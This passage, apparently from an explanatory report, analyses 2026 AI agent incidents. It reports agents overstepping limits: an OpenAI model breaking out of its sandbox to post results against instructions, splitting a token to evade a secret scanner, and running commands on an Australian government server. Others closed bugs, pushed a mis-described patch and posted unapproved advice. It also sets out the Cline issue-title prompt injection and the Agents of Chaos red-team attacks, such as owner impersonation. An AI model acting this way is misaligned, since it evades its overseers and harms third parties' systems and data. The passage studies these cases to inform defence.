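MJ Rathbun's account was less than two weeks old when the agent attacked Shambaugh, and its website identified it as an agent. Other agents have used accounts with a record of contributions, which maintainers use to decide whom to trust. In May 2026, a developer at Fedora, a free Linux operating system, found that an agent seemed to be using the account of someone who had been active in the project's bug tracker since at least 2016. That February, an agent called Kai Gritun had built its own record by sending pull requests to 95 projects in two weeks.

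### Dozens of bugs in Fedora's tracker

Fedora packages software written by other projects, known as upstream projects. A bug in Fedora's tracker, Bugzilla, should stay open until the fix reaches Fedora's users, even if the upstream project has already fixed its own code. The bug should be assigned to someone who can change the affected package.

On 27 May, Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality assurance, wrote to the account's owner, Nathan Giovannini, and copied two public mailing lists. He said the account appeared to be running "some kind of agentic AI system" with erratic results. It had assigned dozens of bugs to itself, although Giovannini didn't seem to maintain any of the packages. It had closed some bugs as soon as it proposed a fix upstream. It had closed others as "not a bug", sometimes with a comment that mostly repeated what the reporter had written.

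In one comment, the agent said a fault was definitely in the firmware (the software built into a device) and told the person who reported the bug to install a particular Intel driver. Williamson found this superficially plausible but thought the recommended step was difficult and could cause problems. Bad advice can be harder to undo than a wrongly closed bug, which a maintainer can reopen in a minute, because a user who follows it may have to repair their computer.

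Williamson thanked Giovannini for trying to help. He asked that the agent stop assigning bugs, changing their status or posting confident advice unless someone who understood the subject had reviewed the action first. This is stricter than most approval steps because the reviewer must know enough to recognize wrong advice.

He then went through everything the account had done in Bugzilla that year. The earliest suspicious entries, from 7 April, changed one bug's severity and priority for no obvious reason. The reassignments began on 12 May and had continued for 15 days when he wrote. He also traced related pull requests to two GitHub accounts and one account at KDE, a project that makes desktop software. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) reports that he followed up on the pull requests to warn other maintainers, and that another Fedora developer, Kevin Fenzi, removed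 the account from its groups so it could no longer reassign or close bugs.

### What the Anaconda patch changed

The agent's most serious change went into Anaconda, Fedora's installer. Users can type extra options for the kernel, the core of the operating system, when they start the installer, for example to work around a hardware fault. Anaconda copies only some of these options to the installed system. Gilmore (2023), in *installer bootargs not carried over to installed system*, had complained that his options disappeared after installation, and Williamson explained that Anaconda preserves only the options on its list.

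The agent's pull request added one entry to that list, `split_lock_detect`. This option controls what Linux does when a program locks memory that crosses a boundary in the processor's cache, which can slow down the whole machine. In the description, the agent claimed that the patch fixed a bug that made installation fail. According to LWN's article, the option seemed unrelated to that bug. The patch also seems unlikely to have fixed a failing installation, because the list only affects how the new system starts after installation.

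When a maintainer objected, the agent replied with justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". *An AI agent submitted code to Fedora* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post that links to the project's release pages, says that the change went out in Anaconda 45.5 on 26 May. The team reverted the change and released 45.6 without it on 2 June. The faulty version was current for a week, including six days after Williamson's warning.

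Press reports are less clear about which changes were released. Borisov writes in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* that Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team confirmed the revert, then said that two related pull requests had already been released in 45.5. The `split_lock_detect` change may have been one of them. Kolman suggested withdrawing the build as a precaution.

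The direct harm was probably small. An extra entry on the list does nothing unless a user types that option. Few people would have received the faulty installer, either, if version 45.5 was meant for Fedora 45. That release was still in development in May, and its post-release cleanup was under way in mid-November, according to *This Week in Fedora* (Wheeler, 2026). The worrying part is that a patch with a wrong description passed review after a maintainer had already objected to it.

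### How replies can wear down an objection

Kolman's description of the exchange is milder than Williamson's. He told the mailing list that the team had spent quite a lot of time reviewing pull requests from what first looked like an eager new contributor. He said the replies were a bit weird but plausible, and the contributor neither argued nor ignored questions. The maintainer may therefore have been persuaded that the patch was right, rather than too tired to keep refusing it.

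Writing a lot can help an agent in either case. Maintainers have reason to take a patient, detailed answer as a sign that a contributor understands the change, because a person has to think to write one. An agent can write one in seconds, whether or not the patch works, but the maintainer still has to read it and check it against the code.

Suppose each reply has a 10% chance of getting a maintainer to accept a bad patch, through persuasion or fatigue. A human contributor who gives up after three replies succeeds 27% of the time. An agent that sends ten replies succeeds 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if its arguments don't improve. The real chance wouldn't stay constant. It might rise as the maintainer tires, or fall as she becomes suspicious; Kolman said that the contributions "started to look off after a while".

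Some programmers were surprised that persistence had worked. In *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, a Hacker News discussion of LWN's article, bawolff wrote that trying to overwhelm a maintainer gets people banned from the projects he takes part in. Another commenter, josephg, advised maintainers to let anyone who badly wants a feature make a fork. In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), Jason Brooks and Brian Proffitt, who manage open-source work at Red Hat, Fedora's sponsor, similarly defend "no" as a legitimate answer to a pull request.

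They are right that a maintainer doesn't owe anyone an endless discussion. But a contributor who stays polite and answers every question gives her no obvious moment to end it, and honest newcomers often need several attempts. She could instead ask for evidence that more explanation can't replace, such as a test in which installation fails without the patch and succeeds with it. Testing an installer this way means starting a virtual machine and watching what happens inside it, which is a lot to ask of a beginner. She would also need to run the test herself, since an agent can invent the output, as in the curl report with fake debugger results.

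### Did somebody steal the account?

Later on 27 May, Giovannini told Williamson privately that somebody had stolen his credentials and that he hadn't run the agent. A public email in his name then said he had regained access to his GitHub and Fedora accounts. It gave a new GitHub account as his official one and said he would mark anything he had personally verified with the word "NATCIOS".

A code word announced on a public mailing list can't verify anything, because an agent or attacker can copy it. Williamson replied that the new GitHub account was an hour old. The recent emails also didn't read much like Giovannini's earlier ones, and they had fairly different headers, the technical lines that record how a message was sent. He suspected that AI had written the emails or helped write them.

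Williamson set out three possibilities. Giovannini might have been telling the truth. He might have run the agent himself and invented the theft. Or the person writing might have been an attacker who still controlled his email. Williamson apologised for raising the second possibility and said he didn't feel qualified to decide between them.

The emails he doubted could have come from an attacker, but a person who had just lost control of his accounts might also open a new one, write from a different device and use AI to polish his English. The account's inactivity between January and April is ambiguous too. Thieves may prefer inactive accounts, but the owner could also have returned after a few months away to try out an agent.

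If the account was stolen, it is unclear why the thief would use it to fix bugs badly. Kolman pointed to the attack on XZ, a compression library, in which a contributor called Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the maintainers' trust before inserting a backdoor, a hidden way into users' systems. He thought the early stage of such an attack could look much like the Fedora agent's activity, though he didn't claim that the agent was preparing one.

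The agent's targets offer some support for this, since they included an installer, a component that handles administrator privileges on the LXQt desktop, and a tool for building software packages, all of which would be useful to an attacker. But they also included an image viewer and an audio program. Williamson found nothing outright malicious, and reassigning dozens of other people's bugs would probably attract attention, which an attacker would want to avoid. On Hacker News, marcus_holmes called the episode an early experiment in an XZ-style attack, while jdub thought it was probably ordinary disrespectful behaviour. The evidence fits jdub's explanation at least as well, although a clumsy attacker would leave much the same evidence.

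Login records could help distinguish between the explanations by showing whether the account was used from a new location or device in April. The agent's main GitHub account is gone, which makes its work there hard to reconstruct. In June, LWN's article still called the motive a mystery.

Who was responsible also depends on the answer. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* treats the theft as fact and concludes that Fedora's AI policy, which holds the human contributor accountable, could not apply. If Giovannini ran the agent, the policy applied and he broke it.

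### What a second login factor protects

Fedora's developers responded to the possibility of theft by discussing two-factor login, which requires a one-time code as well as a password. After the XZ attack, they had discussed making it mandatory but only recommended it for provenpackagers, trusted contributors with unusually wide access to Fedora's packages. In gotmax23's thread, *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*, an administrator reported that 59 of the 114 provenpackagers had no one-time code set up.

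Fedora's steering committee then voted to require two-factor authentication for members of the provenpackager group. Existing members had until 24 September to comply or lose their access (Maxwell 2026, *Two-factor authentication required for provenpackager members*). A draft proposal would extend the requirement to all packagers (decathorpe 2026, *Upcoming Change Proposal for making 2FA mandatory for all packagers*).

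This is a sensible precaution, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the agent. Nothing suggests that Giovannini was a provenpackager. Much of the activity took place on Bugzilla, which has separate accounts and, as the developer Fabio Valentini pointed out, may not support two-factor login. Wheeler reports that Fedora was looking for a replacement for Bugzilla in November. Two-factor login also protects an account only against outsiders. If the owner lets an agent use a logged-in session, the agent also benefits from the owner's reputation.

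### Kai Gritun's record

Kai Gritun used its own account rather than someone else's. In February, it emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the JavaScript database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket. It introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent", claimed "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" and offered to contribute to important projects, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026).

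Socket counted 103 pull requests from the account to 95 repositories in two weeks, or about seven a day. The agent had told Lawson it was an AI, but its GitHub profile didn't mention this. Maintainers who had seen only its pull requests could have mistaken it for a busy human newcomer, and when they merged its work, it could cite those merges in its emails.

The number of merged pull requests is a poor credential without the number submitted. If projects had merged only 10% of the agent's pull requests, it could still have claimed ten merges, the same number as a careful contributor who had ten of eleven merged. According to GitHub, OpenClaw's own maintainers have had to reconsider the social signals they use to decide whom to trust.

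Socket calls this "reputation farming" and warns that such an account could later be used for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker alters software that other software depends on. As a security company, Socket has a commercial interest in the warning. An operator might also want a good record for harmless reasons, such as finding paid work, but a maintainer who sees only the record can't tell the operator's motive.

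### Why an account's history was good evidence

A contributor's long history used to show maintainers that other people had found the work acceptable, and that the contributor had spent months or years on it, which they would waste by misbehaving. Jia Tan proved that someone could fake the second of these, but it took about two years.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this effort matters. Suppose 1,000 newcomers arrive at a project, and 50 of them are hostile or won't take responsibility for their work. Half of the other 950 eventually get ten changes merged. If contributors have to do all the work by hand, only one of the 50 bothers to get that far. Of the 476 contributors with ten merged changes, one is then a bad risk.

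Now suppose that agents do the work, and 20 of the 50 get ten changes merged. The bad risks are now 20 out of 495, or about 4%, which is close to the 5% among newcomers with no record at all. The ten merges still show that the contributor or their agent can write acceptable code, but they are almost no help in judging whether to trust the person behind the account.

This applies most directly to Kai Gritun, whose record was real but quick to produce. The Fedora account's early history was built slowly, before coding agents, but the account may have belonged to someone other than the person using it. On Hacker News, keyle suggested trusting people whose identities were known and consistent before AI, and another user pointed out that the Fedora account would have qualified. The rule would also shut out every new contributor. An agent can also invent contributors, as one did in a UK test described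 below.

Giovannini's old Bugzilla account let the agent reassign and close other people's bugs, but the reputation built over ten years there seems to have done little to get the Anaconda patch merged. The patch came from a separate GitHub account, and Kolman's team thought they were dealing with a newcomer. They seem to have merged it because of the agent's replies.

One proposal in the Hacker News discussion was to go back to having people vouch for each other's cryptographic keys, ideally after meeting in person. An agent can't attend the meeting, but its owner could attend and then give it the key. The commenter crote asked how many people would go to that much trouble to verify their real identity and then let an agent use it unsupervised. Probably few would, but the proposal wouldn't help a capable newcomer who lives far from any other contributor.

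An account's history can still be useful for comparison. Williamson became suspicious of the emails because he could compare them with Giovannini's earlier ones, and the change in the account's behaviour stood out in a tracker that held all its past activity. Kai Gritun had no history to compare, and at least 87 of the 95 projects received exactly one pull request from it. A maintainer who opened its GitHub profile could have noticed the new account and the rush of pull requests in under a minute. An operator could avoid that check by dividing the work among 95 accounts.

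## Messages and requests nobody approved: Meta, OpenAI and an Australian government portal

Fedora's developers never established who was running the agent in their bug tracker. In three other cases from 2026, the operator was a large company or one of its employees, and the company had records of what happened. In each case, an agent did something nobody had approved. At Meta, an employee's agent answered a colleague's question on an internal forum. One OpenAI model opened a public pull request after OpenAI had told it to post its results elsewhere, and another ran commands on an Australian government server.

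### An answer on Meta's forum

The Information made the Meta case public in March 2026, after seeing internal messages and an incident report. A Meta employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer asked an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong. An employee followed it and accidentally gave engineers access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see.

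The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Both rely on The Information, so the difference probably comes from loose paraphrasing. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. It confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

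Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, mostly blamed the person who read the agent's answer. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, Clayton said the agent had only answered a question. A footer identified it as a bot, and the employee's reply showed that they knew this. Clayton added that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

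This is partly right, since a person's bad advice could have done the same damage. But people ask questions on a forum because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily check the one they get. They can normally assume that a colleague who replies has at least thought about the reply. The reader could see from the footer that a bot had written this one, but apparently not that the engineer who ran the bot hadn't agreed to post it.

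An approval step would have given the engineer a chance to catch the error or add that the advice was untested. But the engineer might have approved the advice anyway, because it presumably looked plausible enough for somebody to follow. Restricting the agent's access to data wouldn't have helped much. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed only a person who trusted its output, not privileged access.

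### The pull request OpenAI had ruled out

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model came up with PowerCool, a new schedule for shrinking the adjustments towards the end of training, which improved the result significantly.

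OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat program, but the contest's instructions tell participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, but it spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one, and opened pull request 287 on the public repository.

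Earlier models had also failed to find a way out of the sandbox and had given up on the pull request. Their clean record there was therefore at least partly due to weaker hacking skills, and an operator who took it as a sign of obedience would have trusted the next model too much.

The model may have forgotten the Slack instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and if this one reread the contest's rules before submitting, it would have seen them more recently than the instruction. Forgetting would explain why it chose GitHub, but not why it treated a blocked connection as something to break through. The model's reasoning from that hour would show whether it still remembered the instruction.

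OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, number 287, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions cite it, and together they cut the count from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude read the pull request, used the discovery and credited it.

The recipients benefited, and may have saved weeks of work. But OpenAI could no longer decide whether to share the method. Closing the pull request couldn't undo that, because people had already used the idea, with no way of knowing that the agent wasn't allowed to send it.

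### A monitor for long runs

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done in a session. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

A second incident shows why OpenAI wanted to monitor whole runs. The model was trying to get other systems' private solutions to its assigned problem when a scanner detected an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while its program ran. A check that looked at each action separately could pass every step. The model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

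To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments, and failed. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the reruns, so the results are reasonable evidence that the monitor helps, but weak evidence of how much.

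The monitor is well suited to cases like pull request 287, because the model spent an hour attacking the sandbox before anything left it. The Meta agent did nothing suspicious before its only unauthorised step, which was an ordinary forum post. To stop it, a monitor would have had to recognise that this post needed approval, and it would be simpler to make the agent ask before every post.

### A question about skin medicines

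OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions like those users might ask, and expects the models to answer them from published statistics. In June 2026, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it asked an experimental model about Australian government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

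The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Anyone can request figures from the portal. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the same public page, without an account or password. It read internal files, retrieved credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records.

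Most of the timeline below comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past runs, begun after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July |
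| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The public learns of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |
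| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened, and at least 29 more passed before the email. Services Australia took the last five days to find the email and check the claim. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", which means that other people or agents could have got in the same way during those 88 days.

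### What Kwon told the inquiry

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon opened with an apology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare breach "utterly unacceptable".

Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. He testified that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon said the company had learned that it was better to notify people early, even with partial information.

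He also told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet activity. The week before the hearing, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than in the Medicare case, where the review came weeks after the event, but one example from the week before a hearing doesn't show that OpenAI will always be as quick.

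Anthropic also gave evidence. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none.

### No permission, misread permission and an overridden instruction

The Meta agent seems to have had no permission to post an answer, since its engineer had asked for an analysis and nobody had asked it to reply. The exact wording of the request matters, though, because the agent could have taken "help me answer this" as an invitation to post.

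A case from an Australian gym is a better example of misread permission. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's digital intelligence agency, published a note about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The user had presumably authorised it to book a place in a class, but hadn't explicitly approved this way of getting one.

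With pull request 287, the agent overrode an instruction. OpenAI had named the one place where results could go and had blocked the others.

The Medicare breach is harder to classify. The agent was allowed to look up public statistics on the web, and some of what OpenAI's agents did on other Australian sites could be seen as a misreading of that permission. For example, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau has a public mapping tool that gives every visitor's browser credentials for requesting data. An agent used the tool to request data and received internal settings and logs as well. Giving credentials to every visitor can reasonably be seen as permission to use them, though perhaps not to retrieve everything they give access to.

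Running commands on the Medicare server is much further from looking up a statistic. If the agent's instructions limited it to published data, it disobeyed them. If OpenAI only assumed that limit, the agent stretched a broad permission very far. It had also just failed to get non-public data from another agency, which should have strongly suggested that some data were off limits.

The distinction matters to operators because the remedies differ, though it makes no difference to the customer who lost a place on the waiting list. The gym user could have told the agent not to affect anyone else's booking, and the Meta engineer could have asked for a private draft. A clearer instruction probably wouldn't have done much to prevent pull request 287, because "only to Slack" was already clear. An operator whose agent overrides instructions needs restrictions the agent can't bypass and someone watching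 for attempts to bypass them.

### How often agents send things unasked

In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unwanted behaviour by its models and a plan for releasing more. Three involved uploads nobody had requested. In October 2025, a model that couldn't find a source for an answer uploaded a file to a temporary hosting site and tried to cite it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In April 2026, a group of agents limited to local files struggled to share their work, so one of them put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link.

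The third model had to list large lakes with their names and ID numbers. It had already worked out the correct answer, but the task required a web citation, so it uploaded its own file and cited that without the user's knowledge, as Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes. In at least two of these cases, the agent published something only to meet a sourcing requirement, which suggests that operators should be careful with tasks that are easier to complete by publishing a page.

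OpenAI says these reports describe individual incidents and aren't evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI's wider review, which spans "billions" of training and evaluation runs, gives a very rough sense of scale. By the October hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents.

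If 100 separate runs had affected each of 100 organisations, and the review covered two billion runs, one run in 200,000 would have caused an incident. The true figure could be very different, because the review was unfinished and most runs may never have had a reason to contact anybody. At that rate, an operator who tested an agent a thousand times would almost certainly miss the failure, and a company that ran agents billions of times would cause thousands of incidents.

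### Why contact creates a duty to notify

When an agent makes a mistake in a private workspace, the person it harms can usually see it. NDTV reports that Summer Yue, a safety and alignment director at Meta, said her OpenClaw agent also overrode an instruction, deleting her entire inbox after she had told it to confirm with her before doing anything. Yue could see the damage herself and had nobody to inform except anyone waiting for a reply.

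In the Medicare case, OpenAI's records showed how the agent had got in, but only Services Australia could take the portal offline, change the credentials and check whether anyone else had used the same route. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Albanese said an investigation would look at why government systems hadn't detected it.

Even a stranger who noticed the flaw would have had good reason to report it, since it existed before the agent arrived. OpenAI had a stronger obligation because its own agent had exploited the flaw, taken credentials and written files to the server. An operator that doesn't report such an incident leaves the server's owner exposed to a risk it can't see and never agreed to.

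OpenAI hasn't always applied that test. In spring 2026, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI knew but didn't make it public because, it later said, the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. Whether the behaviour is new matters to researchers, but the wiki's owner would mainly want to know that strangers' agents were writing on the site.

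### Should an operator wait for the facts?

Kwon's first reason for the delay is serious, because an early notice may be wrong and the recipient has to spend time on it either way. Services Australia took several days to confirm OpenAI's claim and needed its penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking systems. If every operator sent a warning whenever an agent behaved oddly, agencies could receive many mistaken reports, as curl did in 2025.

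But OpenAI's notice was still inaccurate after a wait of at least 29 days. Its email said the review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's September statement, as relayed by IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. By then, officials had already repeated this error in an 18 September briefing to their minister, which rated the breach "low impact". An early notice marked as incomplete would have been safer, because the agency could have changed its credentials while OpenAI kept checking.

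The choice of address also mattered. OpenAI was reporting what its own agent had done, but it wrote about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox meant for tip-offs, where staff would naturally sort it with reports from outside researchers. OpenAI had a team in Australia, which the Signals Directorate contacted within a day of hearing about the breach. Someone on that team could have phoned the agency in August.

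A sensible threshold would be to notify third parties whenever an agent gets past their controls, changes something, or takes anything they might need to replace. Ordinary downloads of public pages wouldn't count. This would cover the Medicare server and the gym's waiting list, but not most of what the agents took from the Institute of Health and Welfare, which appears to have been public already. Failed attempts, such as the agents' efforts to bypass the institute's access controls, would require some judgment. A short notice seems worthwhile there because the next attempt might succeed.

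Telling the public is a separate decision. While his staff were still going through the logs, Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure follows similar reasoning, although the portal had been offline for three days and ministers also had their own reasons to control the timing.

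Deadlines for reporting to regulators or publishing incidents may not help the affected party. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act gives companies with the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to a regulator, and two days for the most severe. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI released with its six reports, sets a target of publishing simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within 12. It sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, including ones where OpenAI may have to notify a third party. Kwon's later promise to notify affected parties immediately would fill that gap if OpenAI keeps it. He also said the company would welcome mandatory reporting in Australia.

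Someone who runs a single coding agent has the same duty but fewer ways to meet it. OpenAI could search its records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day in October. An individual operator may have kept no records, and then can't tell anyone what the agent did. A log of every outgoing message and request, stored where the agent can't edit it, would be an inexpensive precaution.

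## When outsiders write back: instructions hidden in issues and messages

An agent may send a message because of a prompt injection in something it read, so a log of its outgoing messages may not show the cause. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular AI coding tool. They probably gained the ability to publish it by using a prompt injection in a bug report to take control of the agent that sorted Cline's issues.

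### Why a model can't tell whose instruction it is reading

A language model reads everything as one long sequence of text, so an issue that the agent reads ends up in the same sequence as the operator's instructions. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But this is a learned tendency, and the right wording in an issue can sometimes overcome it. An agent can also plant such text itself, as one did in a UK test described below.

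Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent defense. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that they can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from.

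A good bug report consists largely of instructions, so telling the agent to ignore all instructions in issues wouldn't work. Someone who reports that the hotel's date library rejects 29 February will say which version to install and what to type, and the agent has to do these things to reproduce the bug. An attacker may ask for something very similar. The difference is whether the operator would want the agent to do it, and the agent has to guess that.

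### The unauthorised Cline release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent running on Claude to respond to new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent could run commands. The maintainers had limited its access to the repository, so it could write in the issue tracker but couldn't change Cline's code.

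That limit was weaker than it looked, because GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a cache, a store of files that saves them from downloading the same things repeatedly. Cline's nightly release job used the same cache as the agent and held the credentials for publishing new versions. Someone who controlled the agent could steal those credentials by tampering with files that the release job would later run.

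Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and described it in his post *Clinejection*. He tested the first step on his own copy of the repository, where the agent ran his code every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. He worked out the later steps without attacking Cline itself, using its configuration and his earlier research on GitHub's cache, for which he had already published an attack tool.

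Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting tool and by email. He tried three more times, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, and received only a ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Cline also began replacing its credentials. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages. They then checked a page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. On 10 February someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have valid credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked them all.

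On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except for an added step that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. By then, version 2.3.0 had been downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to a count by the company StepSecurity quoted in *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

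A researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the added step didn't start its background service. But whoever held the token could just as easily have installed a program that steals passwords.

The release proves that somebody had the token, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how they got it. The issue agent is the most likely route. Khan had noticed odd failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that his own attack tool can cause. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a security researcher's investigation, concludes that the attacker came across Khan's test before Khan published his findings, and then used the same flaw.

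If that is right, the attacker got in before the public disclosure, and Cline's users would have been no safer if Khan had waited the usual 90 days. Running the test where others could find it may have done more harm than disclosing early. Cline could have prevented the release by answering the January report, or by checking the token itself on 9 February.

Cline has not brought the agent back. Rizwan says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. Cline's release jobs no longer use the shared cache, and it has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific automated run. Rizwan compares the old setup to letting every GitHub user run commands on Cline's machines.

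### Agents of Chaos

Taking over Cline's agent required some technical skill, but in a study from the same month, researchers often got what they wanted from agents just by asking.

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, four running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, could chat on Discord, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers wrote to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the attack failed.

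The two Claude agents carried out most requests from a researcher who wasn't their owner, such as listing files, moving data and running commands. The paper gives no percentage because the researchers wanted to show that such failures happen and didn't record every failed attempt. When the same researcher asked both agents to move a file, one complied and the other refused, although they ran on the same model.

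Another researcher told a Kimi agent that he was short of time and needed a list of recent emails. The agent sent him the senders and subjects of 124, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine more that had nothing to do with him. A different agent refused to give out a Social Security number when asked for it directly. When asked for the emails instead, it handed over the one that contained the number, along with a bank account number. (The researchers had planted these details.)

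The agents were also bad at checking who was asking. A researcher changed his Discord display name to the owner's, but the agent noticed that his permanent user ID didn't match the owner's and refused. When he opened a new private channel under the same name, it accepted him as the owner and deleted its memory and configuration files. Later, a researcher used this trick to make an agent email a made-up accusation against a named person to all its contacts. Within minutes, several of them were asking her about it.

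Most of the attacks that failed were recognizable as attacks. One agent refused to follow instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and rejected more than 14 versions of a fake administrator command. Other agents refused to forge an email's sender or to edit stored emails they could reach. Two agents rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and an impostor would have given the same reassurance.

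An attacker therefore did better with a request that looked like ordinary cooperation. One researcher persuaded an agent to help write a set of rules for its chat server and keep a link to them in its memory. He could still edit the document, and later added more rules. The agent followed the new rules, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down.

The agents had almost no restrictions on their tools, and the software was new and buggy, so a careful operator with a newer model could expect fewer failures. The five failed attacks are also weak evidence of safety, because several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

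One case shows why it can be a problem for an agent to do what the people it affects ask. An agent had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained, rejected each remedy the agent offered and demanded a bigger one. The agent ended up deleting names from its memory, showing him a document and agreeing to leave the server. More than a dozen times, it said it had finished responding and then answered the next message. He was entitled to have his name taken down, but not to decide what the agent kept in its files. An agent can much more safely obey "Stop contacting me" from anyone, because an impostor gains very little by asking for that.

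### How often injection works

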